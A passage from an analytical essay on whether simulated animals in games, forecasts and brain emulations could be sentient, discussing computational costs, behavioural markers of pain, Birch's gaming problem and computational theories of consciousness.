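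Understanding also involves simplifying. The team that simulated the fly's nerve cord pruned its network to three neurons that could still produce a walking rhythm. Researchers may therefore need a detailed simulation only until they find the part that explains what they are studying.

### Furnishing a virtual world

Dill (2013) writes in *What is Game AI?* that the one purpose of artificial intelligence in games is to help developers create a compelling experience for the player. A deer in a game should run when the player steps on a twig and limp after an arrow hits it. A convincing limp serves that purpose whether it comes from an animation, a rule or a simulated injury.

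In a video game, physically simulated animals with trained controllers are useful because they can react to slopes and collisions that no animator prepared for. A player would find it hard to tell whether a deer simulated this way also had model neurons copied from those of a real deer.

### Why simulated animals may stay coarse

The most obvious reason to leave out detail is that simulating it takes more computation. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a simple point neuron takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per simulated millisecond. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron, which represents the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, takes from a few hundred to well over a thousand.

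Suppose someone wants to simulate a million fruit flies, with 140,000 neurons each, for a 100-day season. The table compares this with a rule-based model, assuming that the model needs 100 operations per fly per simulated hour. The last column gives the time on El Capitan, a supercomputer that can perform 1.74 billion billion operations per second.

| Model of each fly | Operations for the season | Time at full speed |
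|---|---|---|
| Rule-based agent | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | Less than a microsecond |
| Point neurons, at 20 operations per millisecond | 2.4 × 10²² | About 4 hours |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, at 1,000 operations per millisecond | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | About 8 days |

The rule-based flies would take an ordinary laptop about a minute. The other two would take much longer than the table shows, because it leaves out synapses, which often account for most of the computation, and the time spent moving data. A forecaster who used point neurons would do a hundred billion times as much arithmetic, probably without getting a better forecast.

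Detailed models also need expensive data. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. Even at $100 per neuron, mapping a fly's brain would cost $14 million. But researchers have to pay this only once for each species, and anyone can then copy the result, so a studio that would never pay for a connectome might still use one.

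Another reason to expect simulated animals to be coarse is that modellers can replace a slow, detailed model with a fast approximation. They run the detailed model many times and train a neural network to predict its outputs from its inputs. Statisticians call the result an "emulator", but it is a simulation in the sense used here, because it learns to match the detailed model's outputs, not the causes behind them.

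In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London trained artificial networks to predict the output of a detailed model of a neuron from a rat's cortex, and needed five to eight layers to do it well. Someone could replace every neuron in a brain model with such a network and keep the wiring between them. Replacing the whole simulated animal with one network would save far more computation, but would preserve only the animal's responses.

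Zanichelli and colleagues note that networks with few biological assumptions need more data than anyone has collected, even for the worm. A network trained to imitate a detailed model doesn't have this problem, since the model can generate as much data as the trainers want. But somebody has to build and run the detailed model first. If 10,000 detailed simulated fish provided the data to train a network that then stood in for a billion, we would still have to ask whether the 10,000 were sentient.

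Simulators can also save computation by adding detail only where someone is looking. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003) that a simulator wouldn't need to model the microscopic structure of the earth's interior to convince simulated people that their world is real, and could represent distant stars very crudely. If somebody looked through a microscope, the program could fill in what they saw at that moment.

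Game developers already do something similar. In *Level of Detail AI for Virtual Characters in Games and Simulation*, Wißner, Kistler and André simplified several aspects of characters' behaviour, borrowing the idea from 3D graphics, where distant objects get simpler shapes. They tested both how much computing this saved and what viewers perceived. In *Perceptually Realistic Behavior through Alibi Generation*, Sunshine-Hill and Badler (2010) described a program that simulates pedestrians in only a small part of a virtual city at a time. It uses approximations that need little computing, with a statistical guarantee that viewers can't tell the result from the full simulation. When a pedestrian attracts attention, the program invents a plausible purpose for them, called an "alibi".

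A virtual forest could treat its animals the same way, and so contain many signs of suffering that never took place. When a visitor came across a deer, for example, the program could generate a scar and a history to match, without ever having simulated an attack.

There may be limits to how much detail a simulator can leave out. Bostrom considered simulations in which most people are "shadow-people", simulated just well enough that the others notice nothing odd. He doubted that shadow-people would necessarily need much less computation than fully simulated people, and said it wasn't obvious that something could behave exactly like a human without being conscious. A deer that a visitor sees for ten seconds would be much easier to simulate convincingly with little detail. A virtual dog that lives with its owner for years would be closer to Bostrom's case, because it would need consistent habits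 and memories.

### Why some may become more detailed

Researchers studying brains and drugs have a reason to simulate animals neuron by neuron, because a simulation that matched only an animal's outputs would not serve their purpose. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a Glance* presents emulations as a way to study how neurological diseases arise. These projects would probably start with few animals, since even one accurate virtual fly would be valuable. The number could rise quickly if drug companies began running thousands of trials on copies of that fly.

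Simulated evolution could produce complicated animals even if researchers didn't set out to make them. If creatures that avoid injury leave more offspring, selection will favour whatever internal states make them avoid it, and researchers may not know what those states are until they examine the evolved networks. Evolution might also produce only a simple reflex, which is the more likely outcome in a small world with one kind of predator and one kind of food. Richer worlds, where animals have to remember places or predict one another, would give complex controllers more of an advantage.

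The cost argument weakens as computing gets cheaper, though perhaps more slowly than people expect. Zanichelli and colleagues report that peak processing speed has tripled about every two years, while the rate at which chips can read from memory has grown only 1.6-fold in the same time. Over a decade, processing speed therefore grows 243-fold and memory speed about tenfold. Large brain simulations depend heavily on memory, so they speed up less than peak processing does.

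Once computing is cheap enough, programmers' time costs more than computing. A studio might then find it easier to put the same large, general-purpose network in every animal than to write separate rules for deer, wolves and crows. If that network had memory, a sense of injury and the ability to learn, every animal would have them, including background animals that didn't need them.

Simulated animals with evolved controllers or general-purpose networks might be sentient without copying any real neurons. This depends on whether sentience requires a real animal's circuitry or only the right kind of processing. If the right processing is enough, counting only simulations that contain connectomes would miss some of the most important cases.

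People also add detail for reasons unrelated to performance. A short script would play Doom better than a fly's connectome does, but hobbyists used the connectome because it was free and interesting. The argument that people will choose the simplest adequate model applies best to those with a narrow task.

### Whether accuracy or realism requires lifelike brains

Tomasik makes separate claims about accuracy and realism. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* imagines warring artificial intelligences that plan by simulating many possible battles, and says they would have to simulate the details "for reasons of accuracy".

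A planner needs to accurately predict the consequences that affect its decision, which may take much less than simulating a battle in full detail. In 2020 DeepMind published MuZero, a program that plans its moves in Go and chess using a model it has learned. The model predicts only what the planning requires, such as which moves are promising and who is likely to win, and doesn't have to reconstruct the board. MuZero still matched the strongest earlier program at Go. Tomasik accepts that future planners will probably use something better than today's search methods, but he expects some kind of simulation to remain important.

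His claim is more plausible when the outcome depends on what an intelligent opponent will decide. To predict what a clever general will do in an unfamiliar situation, a planner might have to reproduce much of the general's reasoning, but would rarely need to simulate the general's horse in similar detail.

The claim about realism comes from Tomasik's 2014 essay on virtual wildlife, in which nature lovers give their virtual animals lifelike brains "to enhance the realism". If realism means that visitors can't tell virtual animals from real ones, game developers' methods give a strong reason to doubt the claim. Visitors see behaviour, usually briefly, and a designer can make it more convincing with far fewer resources by improving the animals' bodies and controllers than by giving them lifelike brains.

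Tomasik suggests that environmentalists who value nature for its own sake might simulate it on a large scale, perhaps especially where no human would intrude. Filling in details only when someone looks would be useless to them, since nobody would be looking. They would want the animals to live real lives, so a simulation that only looked convincing would fail by their standard. It is hard to guess how many people would want this, or whether they would still want it after thinking about how most wild animals die.

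In the essay on future suffering, Tomasik also imagines a superintelligence that simulates evolution on many kinds of planets to learn what extraterrestrials might be like, and scientists who simulate organisms that might have existed. Neither could train a fast substitute for the simulation, because they wouldn't yet have the results to train it on. To learn what kinds of minds evolve, they might have to run the creatures' controllers over many generations.

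Large-scale studies of how minds evolve are a stronger case for Tomasik's worry than war games or virtual parks. They could involve enormous numbers of animals with complex controllers, most of which would die young if the simulated ecosystems resembled real ones. Forecasts and games may also involve millions of animals, but they need very little internal detail in each one. Brain research needs much more detail, but only in a few animals.

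## Functional markers of sentience applied to simulated animals

A researcher who lets simulated animals evolve for thousands of generations might see one guard an injured leg and not know what inside it caused the behaviour. In a crab or a bee, guarding an injury would be a marker, which is an observable behaviour or mechanism that biologists take as evidence of sentience. Whether it is also evidence in a simulated animal depends on why markers count as evidence in real ones.

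### What gives a marker its force

A marker is evidence of sentience if sentient beings are more likely to have it than beings that feel nothing. *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness* gives a formula for consciousness that works equally well for sentience:

odds after seeing the marker = odds before × P(marker | sentient) / P(marker | not sentient)

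Suppose someone gives crabs a 10 percent chance of being sentient, or odds of 1 to 9. If a sentient animal has an 80 percent chance of weighing harm against reward, and an unfeeling one has a 20 percent chance, then seeing a crab do this multiplies the odds by 4 and raises the probability to 31 percent. Suppose a programmer then gives a crab in a game the same behaviour because players like it. The game crab would behave this way whether or not it felt anything, so the behaviour doesn't change the odds that it is sentient.

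The numbers for the real crab are invented, and nobody knows the true ones. Biologists can still make rough guesses, because crabs and humans share ancestors and have nervous systems made of similar cells, and because crabs didn't evolve to convince people that they feel pain. *A Cross-Entropy Audit (CEA) for Consciousness Tests* (2026) discusses what Browning and Veit call the extrapolation problem, which is that researchers need further background assumptions to apply an indicator validated on humans to animals or machines.

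### Eight criteria for pain

The best-known list of markers comes from *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021), which drew on more than 300 studies of animals such as octopuses and crabs. Crump, Browning and colleagues (2022) explain the reasoning behind the list in *Sentience in decapod crustaceans*. The list revises criteria from 1991, which were too narrow in requiring opioid receptors and too lenient in letting a mere reflex qualify.

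| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Nociception | Receptors that respond to harmful stimuli |
| Sensory integration | Brain regions that can combine information from different senses |
| Integrated nociception | Pathways from the harm receptors to those brain regions |
| Analgesia | The body's own chemicals, or drugs such as painkillers, change the response to harm in the way that pain relief would |
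| Motivational trade-offs | A central process that weighs harm against reward on a common measure of value |
| Flexible self-protection | Behaviour such as wound-tending that probably involves representing where the injury is |
| Associative learning | Learning to link harm with a neutral stimulus, or learning new ways to avoid harm |
| Analgesia preference | When injured, the animal learns to take painkillers, prefers places that offer them, or puts them ahead of needs such as food |

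A second stimulus can inhibit a reflex even in sea anemones, which have no central nervous system. Crump and colleagues therefore don't count a trade-off as a marker of sentience if direct inhibition of a reflex would explain it. They also don't count it as learning when an animal only becomes more or less sensitive to a repeated stimulus.

No criterion is conclusive by itself. Even a rat's spinal cord, disconnected from the brain, can perform simple forms of learning and trade-offs. Crump and colleagues therefore grade the evidence by how many criteria an animal meets with high confidence. Seven or eight is "very strong evidence", five or six is strong, three or four is substantial, and two is some evidence. Below that, sentience is "unknown or unlikely". True crabs meet five. Adult flies meet six, according to Gibbons, Crump and colleagues (2022), in *Can insects feel pain?*

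### Unlimited associative learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka look for one demanding ability, unlimited associative learning, instead of eight separate signs. An animal with this ability can learn that a combination of features predicts food even if no single feature does. It can also learn about entirely new stimuli, connect events separated by a gap in time, build one association on another, and quickly change how much it values something when circumstances change.

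Ginsburg and Jablonka argue that an animal can do all this only if it has several capacities that together are enough for consciousness in living organisms. These include selective attention, short-term memory, a flexible system for weighing needs, and a way to tell its own movements from changes in the world. Information from the senses, memory and evaluation must also be available throughout the system. They treat this learning as a sign that consciousness has evolved in an animal's lineage.

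Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023), in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, doubt that flexible learning is a reliable marker of sentience in software. A program might learn as flexibly as an animal by some other method, without the capacities that make such learning significant in animals.

### Indicators taken from theories of consciousness

Butlin's team prefers to examine how a system works, using a list of 14 "indicator properties" taken mostly from scientific theories of consciousness. They assume that the right computations are necessary and sufficient for consciousness. They think a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious, but don't claim that any particular set guarantees it. A later version, *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), also allows for indicators from future theories.

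| Source | Number | What the system needs |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing theory | 2 | Perception that feeds results back into its own processing and forms an organised, integrated picture |
| Global workspace theory | 4 | Specialised modules working in parallel, a workspace with limited capacity, broadcast from it to every module, and attention that depends on the system's current state |
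| Higher-order theories | 4 | Perception that can be noisy or generated from within, monitoring that separates reliable perceptions from noise, beliefs and actions that rely on this monitoring, and a smooth, sparse code for qualities such as colour |
| Attention schema theory | 1 | A predictive model of its own attention that helps to control it |
| Predictive processing | 1 | Perception that works by predicting its inputs |
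| Agency and embodiment | 2 | Learning from feedback to pursue goals, and a model of how its outputs affect its inputs |

These are indicators of consciousness, not of sentience. Butlin and colleagues did not examine theories of valence, though they suspect that many conscious agents would have valenced experiences, since agents have to evaluate their options.

"Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence" applies its last two indicators, agency and embodiment, to a 2019 virtual rat trained by reinforcement learning to perform four tasks. According to the paper, this training was sufficient for agency. The rat's network could also retain information about its recent movements, so it might have learned a model of its own body. But nothing in the rat's surroundings changed unless the rat changed it, and a fixed set of movements, such as running and rearing, might have been enough for the tasks.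 The rat may therefore have learned to act without learning to distinguish itself from the world.

The rat did fairly well on these two indicators even though nothing about it involves pain. It would do badly on the eight criteria, which are mostly about how an animal responds to harm.

### Scoring four simulated animals

The table below applies five markers to four of the models described earlier: the sheep in *Wolf Sheep Predation Simple*, the flybody model with its finished walking controller, OpenWorm's default worm, and Shiu's model of the fly brain. The first four markers come from the eight criteria. The fifth, a negative state that outlasts its cause, is one of the signs of emotion that researchers looked for in shocked worms.

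| Marker | Sheep | Flybody | OpenWorm | Shiu's fly brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm detection | No | No | Has the neurons, but they receive no input | Bitter taste only |
| Integration of senses | No | Yes | Unknown | Shown only within taste |
| Trade-offs | No | No | Unknown | Direct inhibition only |
| Associative learning | No | Only during training | No | No |
| Lasting negative states | No | No | Unknown | Probably not |

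*Harm detection.* The simulated sheep can't sense wolves, and nothing can damage flybody. OpenWorm's simulated body never stimulates the neurons that detect harm. The fly brain model responds when modellers activate its bitter-sensing neurons. Bitterness often signals poison, so the response deserves partial credit, but the model has no nerve cord to carry signals from an injured leg.

*Integration of senses.* The sheep senses only whether it is standing on grass, so it has nothing to integrate. Flybody's controller combines readings of balance, touch and posture, so it passes, but almost any neural network with several kinds of input would pass too. In OpenWorm, signals from different senses could meet in shared neurons, though the results would depend on guessed connection strengths. Birch describes a real worm neuron that helps the animal steer by tracking its head position in one part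 of the cell and the strength of an odour in another. OpenWorm's neurons can't do this because each is modelled as a single compartment. The fly model includes the brain's wiring for combining the senses, but the clearest demonstration involves two tastes, sugar and bitter, rather than two different senses.

*Trade-offs.* The sheep's energy doesn't affect where it goes, and flybody has no needs or injuries to weigh. OpenWorm's worm might weigh danger against the smell of food, but this would again depend on its connection strengths. In the fly brain, bitterness suppresses feeding through the kind of direct inhibition that Crump and colleagues don't count as a trade-off.

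*Associative learning.* The sheep's rules and the connections in the worm and fly models never change, and flybody's controller stopped learning when its training ended.

*Lasting negative states.* The sheep's energy level carries over from one step to the next, but a low level doesn't change its behaviour. Flybody's controller has no memory. OpenWorm's standard run is far too short to reveal a state like the one that follows a shock in real worms. In the simulated fly brain, the effects of an event soon fade unless loops in the network sustain them.

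Several of these entries are more certain than biologists' findings about real animals usually are. Gibbons, Crump and colleagues found gaps in the evidence about insects but no good evidence that any insect failed a criterion, whereas anyone can confirm the sheep's failures by reading its program. Under the grading scheme, an animal that meets at most one criterion is unlikely to be sentient if good research shows that the others are absent, but its sentience is unknown if nobody has tested them. By this standard, the sheep and flybody are unlikely to be sentient, and the sentience of OpenWorm's worm is closer to unknown.

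### A trade-off in three lines of code

A programmer could improve the sheep's score in a few minutes. In Mesa's version of the model, sheep can already detect grass and wolves in neighbouring cells. This simplified code gives such a sheep a trade-off between hunger and danger:

```
def score(cell):
    return (20 - energy) * cell.grass - 10 * cell.wolves
move_to(max(neighbours, key=score))
```

Here `cell.grass` is 1 if the cell has grass and 0 otherwise, and `cell.wolves` is the number of wolves nearby. Suppose the sheep can choose between a grassy cell with one wolf nearby and a bare cell with none, which scores 0. With 15 units of energy, the sheep scores the grassy cell at 5 − 10 = −5 and stays away. With 5 units, it scores the same cell at 15 − 10 = 5 and goes there. If a second wolf is nearby, the score falls to 15 − 20 = −5, and even the hungry sheep stays away.

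This resembles the behaviour of worms at the fructose ring, and the sheep also has the common measure of value that Crump and colleagues look for. Other markers are just as easy to program. The programmer could add a plant that changes the 10 to a 5 when a sheep eats it, as a painkiller might. A sheep with 12 units of energy would then approach the grass near one wolf, since 8 − 5 is positive, but would stay away without the plant. The programmer could also add a variable called "fear" that rises after an attack and makes the sheep more cautious. If it fell by 5 percent at each step, it would take about 14 steps to halve.

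These markers give us little reason to think the simulated sheep feels anything. Birch suggests that lists of markers capture a small sample of a much larger cluster of properties that go with sentience, many of them still unknown. A crab that makes a trade-off may have the rest of the cluster too, but the sheep's programmer has built only the markers on the list.

### The gaming problem

Birch calls a more general version of this the gaming problem. A system games a set of criteria if it produces the markers of a capacity because people regard them as markers, but lacks the capacity itself. He compares such systems to oil companies that met the published criteria of investment funds meant to exclude them.

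Markers of sentience can be gamed without anyone intending to deceive. Researchers at Imperial College London built robotic patients whose faces show pain when a trainee doctor presses too hard. The designers copied these expressions from humans, so the expressions are no evidence of pain in the robots, though a visitor who didn't know this might think the robots were suffering.

Meeting every criterion can even be a reason for suspicion. Birch notes that a company that meets every environmental indicator might be less likely to be green than one that misses a few. Similarly, a simulated sheep that met all eight criteria but showed no other sign of pain would look as though someone had designed it to meet them.

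Birch thinks the problem is most serious for systems trained on large amounts of human writing, images or video, which contain detailed information about what people find convincing. The problem is milder for virtual animals trained on recordings of real ones, such as a virtual rat that copies a limp.

Birch says the problem "does not arise at all" for neuron-by-neuron emulations. If an emulated insect, fish or mouse behaved in the ways that made the original a sentience candidate, he would count the emulation as a candidate too. This makes sense as long as the copied neurons produce the behaviour. In Eon's fly, separate code moved the legs, and in the digital sphinx, a trained decoder controlled the walking. In hybrids like these, a marker could come entirely from the added part.

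Artificial evolution can also produce markers of sentience without copying. Birch mentions a study of simulated robots with 410 artificial neurons each, whose connections evolved over generations but never changed during a robot's life. He then imagines agents as complex as fruit flies that evolve for thousands of generations and begin to tend wounds, avoid places where they were hurt, and make trade-offs. They have never encountered a real insect, so they can't be imitating one, and Birch would treat them as sentience candidates.

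The argument is a strong reply to the charge of imitation, but evolution might also produce something like the three-line rule, because a simple rule can be enough to keep an animal alive. If the researchers let only the agents that pass tests for pain reproduce, the agents will evolve to pass the tests, so the gaming problem returns.

### Looking for markers inside the computation

Birch responds to gaming by proposing that researchers look for "deep computational markers" in how a system processes information. One example would be signs that a network had learned to broadcast information through a global workspace even though nobody designed it to. This is difficult to check in a large language model because researchers can't easily read the algorithms it has learned.

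Small simulated animals are easier to inspect. If a simulated insect guards an injured leg, researchers can trace where the injury signal goes. It might affect only the movement of that leg, or it might also change what the insect remembers, whether it eats and how willing it is to explore. These broader effects would be better evidence of something like pain, even if the guarding looked the same in both cases.

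Deliberate design is also less of a problem for a deep marker than for a behavioural one. A designer can give a simulated animal a pained face without giving it pain, because the face is at most a symptom. Global workspace theory holds that a global workspace makes information conscious. If the theory is right, a system with a real workspace is conscious even if somebody built the workspace on purpose.

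It is hard to decide what counts as a real marker of sentience in a simulated animal. Butlin and colleagues point out that people can read theories of consciousness so strictly that only human brains qualify, or so loosely that very simple programs do. Birch finds it troubling that engineers could probably soon build minimal versions of some of the mechanisms these theories describe, in systems with little intelligence and no body. He thinks this might mean that the theories are immature, but he still wants to take seriously the risk that such systems are sentient.

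*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical model for combining such evidence. The model gives more weight to evidence about a system's fine-grained organisation than to evidence about its surface behaviour. But its estimates of the probability that current large language models are conscious range from less than 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on which theories the user favours and how the user interprets the evidence. Examining a system's internal organisation therefore doesn't remove the need to choose between theories.

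### Whether tests for animals carry over to software

Some researchers think that tests for sentience in animals are also useful for machines. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that "the same toolkit applies". On this view, richer and more flexible behaviour strengthens the analogy with beings we already think are conscious, but doesn't settle whether a machine is conscious. The philosopher Leonard Dung accepts that an engineer could build an unfeeling machine to pass almost any test, but he thinks the best animal tests are still informative about machines not built specifically to pass them. By that standard, we should ignore the trade-off programmed in three lines, but not an evolved simulated animal that unexpectedly began to guard its wounds.

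Critics reply that a marker can be unreliable in a new kind of system. The Transmitter's *Babies, bees and bots on the hunt for markers of consciousness* discusses a brain response called the global effect, which some researchers use as a marker of consciousness in adults. The response might not mean the same thing in infants, and finding it in an AI system would be little or no evidence of consciousness.

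McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, makes the most general version of this objection. He imagines an AI that has all 14 of Butlin's indicators, either because it is conscious or because it mirrors conscious processes without experiencing anything. Everything we know about consciousness comes from living organisms, so he thinks our evidence hits an "epistemic wall" when we apply it to AI. He allows cautious conclusions about octopuses, but thinks we should neither affirm nor deny that such an AI is conscious.

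Nobody has independently confirmed that octopuses or simulated animals are conscious. Inferring sentience from markers seems safer for octopuses because they are living animals, as humans are, but that matters only if consciousness might depend on being alive. We can't use markers to find out whether it does, because a perfect emulation of a fly would behave like the fly and show the same patterns of activity whether or not software can feel.

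McClelland's argument is therefore good at showing that markers can't establish whether *any* program could feel, but it leaves them a smaller job. The probability that a simulated animal is sentient can be split into two parts:

P(it feels) = P(software can feel) × P(it feels, if software can)

Suppose someone gives the first part, that software can feel at all, a probability of 30 percent. If they think a faithful emulation of a fly would then have a 50 percent chance of feeling something, the overall probability is 15 percent. If they give Stark's sheep one chance in a million on the same assumption, the overall probability is 0.00003 percent. Markers can help with the second part, and so with deciding which simulated animals deserve more attention. McClelland would say the evidence can't justify the 30 percent, or any other figure for the first part. But he also thinks people can learn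 enough about artificial sentience to guide their decisions while remaining agnostic about artificial consciousness.

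## The level of detail that computational theories of consciousness require

If software can feel, whether a program feels presumably depends on what it computes. Computational theories of consciousness try to describe the relevant computations. Most of these theories don't mention neurons, so a simple program might meet their conditions even if a complete simulation of a worm's nervous system does not.

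### What computational functionalism leaves open

*Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, defines computational functionalism as the claim that some sort of computational state is both necessary and sufficient for subjective experience. On this view, living cells matter to experience only because of the computations they carry out, and a computer that carried out the same computations would have the same experiences.

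"The same" needs a standard of comparison. Let O(A, g) be a description of how system A is organised at grain g, where the grain is the level of description. Computational functionalism then says that for some grain g:

if O(A, g) = O(B, g), then A and B have the same experiences

The computational view of consciousness doesn't by itself determine how closely a simulation must match an animal. If it only has to match a description as coarse as "weighs hunger against danger", the simulated sheep that makes this trade-off in three lines of code already does. If it has to match the state of every ion channel, no existing program matches even a worm.

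The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description for any system that processes information, and Chandaria and colleagues use them to make the question more precise. The *computational* level specifies which outputs the system produces from which inputs. The *algorithmic* level specifies the steps in between, and the *implementation* level specifies the physical parts that carry them out. Despite its name, computational functionalism is a claim about the algorithmic level.

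Suppose two simulated sheep each have to find their most urgent need, and both have hunger 3, thirst 7, injury 9 and tiredness 4. One sheep's program goes through the list in order, keeping the larger number each time, so it compares 3 with 7, then 7 with 9, then 9 with 4. The other sheep's program compares 3 with 7 and 9 with 4 at the same time, then compares the larger number from each pair, 7 and 9. Both programs always pick the same need, so they are identical at Marr's computational level, but they differ at the algorithmic level. Either program could run on a laptop or, in principle, on a network of neurons.

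Chandaria and colleagues define the "critical level" as the coarsest level of description that still includes everything relevant to consciousness. Someone who thinks only behaviour matters would say the two sheep can't differ in experience, while a computational functionalist can say they might.

However, the algorithmic level can be described at many grains. A program can compare 7 with 9 by subtracting one from the other or by checking their binary digits from left to right. Two programs that both scan a list but compare its numbers differently use the same algorithm at a coarse grain and different algorithms at a finer one. Brains present the same problem, since the steps in a single decision can be described as choosing food over safety, as one group of neurons inhibiting another, or as sodium channels opening.

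### What five theories require of a simulated animal

The table summarises what five kinds of theory imply. In it, a coarse program is one that copies no neurons, such as the sheep with some extra routines. A faithful worm model is a neuron-by-neuron emulation that reproduces the real activity of *C. elegans*. Nobody has built one.

| Theory | What it requires | Could a coarse program have it? | Would a faithful worm model have it? |
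|---|---|---|---|
| Global workspace | Specialised processes compete, and all of them receive the winner's information | Yes | Doubtful |
| Higher-order | The system represents its own mental states | Yes, on a loose reading | Probably not |
| Recurrent processing | Later stages of perception feed back to earlier ones | Yes | Yes, on a loose reading |
| Attention schema | The system has a model of its own attention | Yes, on a loose reading | Probably not |
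| Midbrain and core affect | The system ranks its bodily needs and, on the midbrain view, models its body moving in space | Yes, if the general kind of computation is enough | Disputed |

A programmer could build a global workspace into a simulated sheep that has separate routines for grazing, fleeing and navigating. At each step, every routine submits a message with a priority score, and the message with the highest score goes to all the routines. If "wolf to the north" wins, the navigation routine plans a path south and the grazing routine stops. The worm's circuits for moving forwards and backwards also compete, but the winner determines how the worm moves rather than informing many other processes. The worm's reaction to repeated harm also has no single controller, which is weak evidence against a workspace.

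A trained controller might also develop a workspace that nobody designed. Chandaria and colleagues describe research on language models in which a small set of internal representations influences many later computations during a single pass through the network. Whether this amounts to a global workspace is contested. If it does, flybody's feedforward design doesn't rule out a workspace, though a workspace would be of little use for controlling only posture and walking.

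In higher-order theories, seeing a wolf is conscious only if the animal also represents itself as seeing a wolf. A simulated sheep might meet this requirement by storing a second record, "I am detecting a wolf, with 80 percent reliability", and using it to decide whether to run, though a stricter reading would require something closer to a thought. Nobody has found neurons in the worm C. elegans that represent its own perceptions. Its RIM neurons make the danger-sensing ASH neurons more sensitive, but changing a signal isn't the same as representing it. If the real worm has no higher-order states, even a perfectly detailed simulation of it won't have any either.

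Recurrent processing theory holds that the first sweep of signals through the visual system is unconscious, and that experience begins when later stages send signals back to earlier ones. Two small networks could do this if one detected edges and the other used them to classify the animal, then adjusted the edge detector. Flybody's finished controller has no such feedback. The worm has many feedback loops, including the one from RIM to ASH. But Chandaria and colleagues point out that loops also occur throughout the human brain, including in circuits that researchers don't associate with consciousness. A stricter reading requires feedback that binds features such as colour and shape into one scene, and the worm has no eyes that could form an image.

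According to attention schema theory, awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. A program could model its own attention by recording what it is processing, predicting how long it will stay on that task, and using the prediction to decide when to switch. Hunger changes which signals affect the worm most, which is at best a simple form of attention. There is no evidence that the worm also models this process.

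On the midbrain view that Barron and Klein apply to insects, an animal in a video game might qualify as sentient if it maps its surroundings, tracks its own movements and acts on its most urgent need. The simulated trout that weigh the risk of starvation against the risk of predators already do part of this. Whether a faithful worm model would qualify depends on how one interprets the real worm's success in mazes.

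Core-affect views start from feelings such as hunger and pain, which they connect with keeping the body in a safe condition. On these views, a detailed body may matter more than detailed neurons. An emulation of every neuron in a worm would have nothing to regulate unless it also included something like a gut and an energy store. A coarse program could include both as simple variables. However, some versions of the view require the system to keep itself alive, and updating a variable for energy doesn't meet that requirement.

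Most answers in the table depend on how strictly one reads the theory. In human brains, for example, information seems to enter the workspace through a sudden burst of activity that sustains itself across distant regions. The sheep's bidding system meets the theory's requirements if only the sharing of information matters, but not if the burst is essential.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

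The best-known argument for computational functionalism approaches grain from the other direction, starting with a conscious brain and changing what it is made of. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, imagines himself at a basketball game, looking at bright red and yellow uniforms. The argument has six steps:

1. Assume, in order to test the idea, that a silicon copy of his brain, Robot, has the same organisation neuron by neuron but no experiences.
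2. Between Chalmers and Robot there is a series of systems, each with a few more neurons replaced by chips. Each chip responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did, so every system in the series behaves identically.
3. Somewhere along the series experience must either vanish suddenly or fade gradually.
4. It is implausible that it vanishes suddenly. Replacing one neuron would wipe out a whole field of experience, and no known law of nature has jumps like that.
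5. It is implausible that it fades. Halfway along is Joe, who sees only a tepid pink but sincerely says that the uniforms are bright red. Joe is rational and attentive, and nothing in his thinking has malfunctioned, yet he is wrong about everything he is experiencing.
6. So the assumption is probably false, and Robot has experiences too.

A second thought experiment is meant to show that Robot's experiences would also be of the same kind. Surgeons install a silicon backup for part of the brain, with a switch between the two circuits. If silicon produced a blue experience where neurons produced a red one, flipping the switch repeatedly would change the person's experience between red and blue, but the person wouldn't notice even while paying full attention. By the same reasoning, switching to silicon couldn't turn a person's agony into pleasure without the person noticing.

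The argument is harder to apply to a fly. Step 5 depends on Joe's false beliefs about his own experience, and a fly probably has no beliefs about its experience, so a half-silicon fly whose pain had faded wouldn't be mistaken about anything. Chalmers can reply that it would be odd for silicon to support human pain but not a fly's. This extension is reasonable, but it depends on the human case and not on anything implausible about the fly.

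Even for humans, Chalmers's argument doesn't show how coarse a copy could be and still be conscious. His conclusion applies to systems with the same organisation "at a fine enough grain", meaning fine enough to determine everything they are disposed to do. He thinks the neural level is probably fine enough and that a coarser level might be too.

Suppose the surgeons replaced whole blocks of neurons with parts that sent the right signals to the rest of the brain but didn't copy the neurons inside each block. If each block held ten neurons, almost all of the brain's organisation would survive, including whatever produces Joe's judgements about colour. If one block held the entire brain, its replacement could be a giant table of stored responses. The table would still produce the words "bright red", but we couldn't assume that it was judging anything, so we couldn't say it was making a bizarre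 mistake. Step 5 therefore fails once the blocks are large enough, but the argument doesn't show how large that is.

This matters for the shortcuts that modellers use to save computation. An emulated fish that replaces each neuron with a small artificial network, but keeps the original wiring between neurons, is close to the case Chalmers describes. One large network trained to imitate the whole fish is close to the single block. The argument does not establish whether the large network would have experiences.

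The neuron-replacement argument doesn't cover every model that has one unit per neuron, because each replacement has to do everything for the rest of the brain that the original neuron did. The units in Shiu's fly brain model don't release neuropeptides or change their connections, so replacing a real fly's neurons with them would soon change how the fly behaved.

### Objections to the replacement argument

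The philosopher Cao (2022), in *Multiple realizability and the spirit of functionalism*, doubts that anything very different from a neuron could do a neuron's job. Besides firing, neurons exchange gases such as nitric oxide, which spread without synapses, and respond to molecules that also supply or regulate the cell's energy. They also change their own structure, which changes how they respond later. Sometimes the working unit may be a single branch of a neuron, not the whole cell. Non-neuronal cells matter too. In fruit flies, cells called astrocytes directly control some behaviour, including startle responses.

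Chalmers had already answered some of Cao's doubts. If glial cells matter, the surgeons have to replace them as well. If silicon can't do a neuron's job, no silicon copy has the same organisation, so his principle doesn't apply to silicon. Cao agrees that her doubts are compatible with the principle, since it concerns what would follow if such a copy existed.

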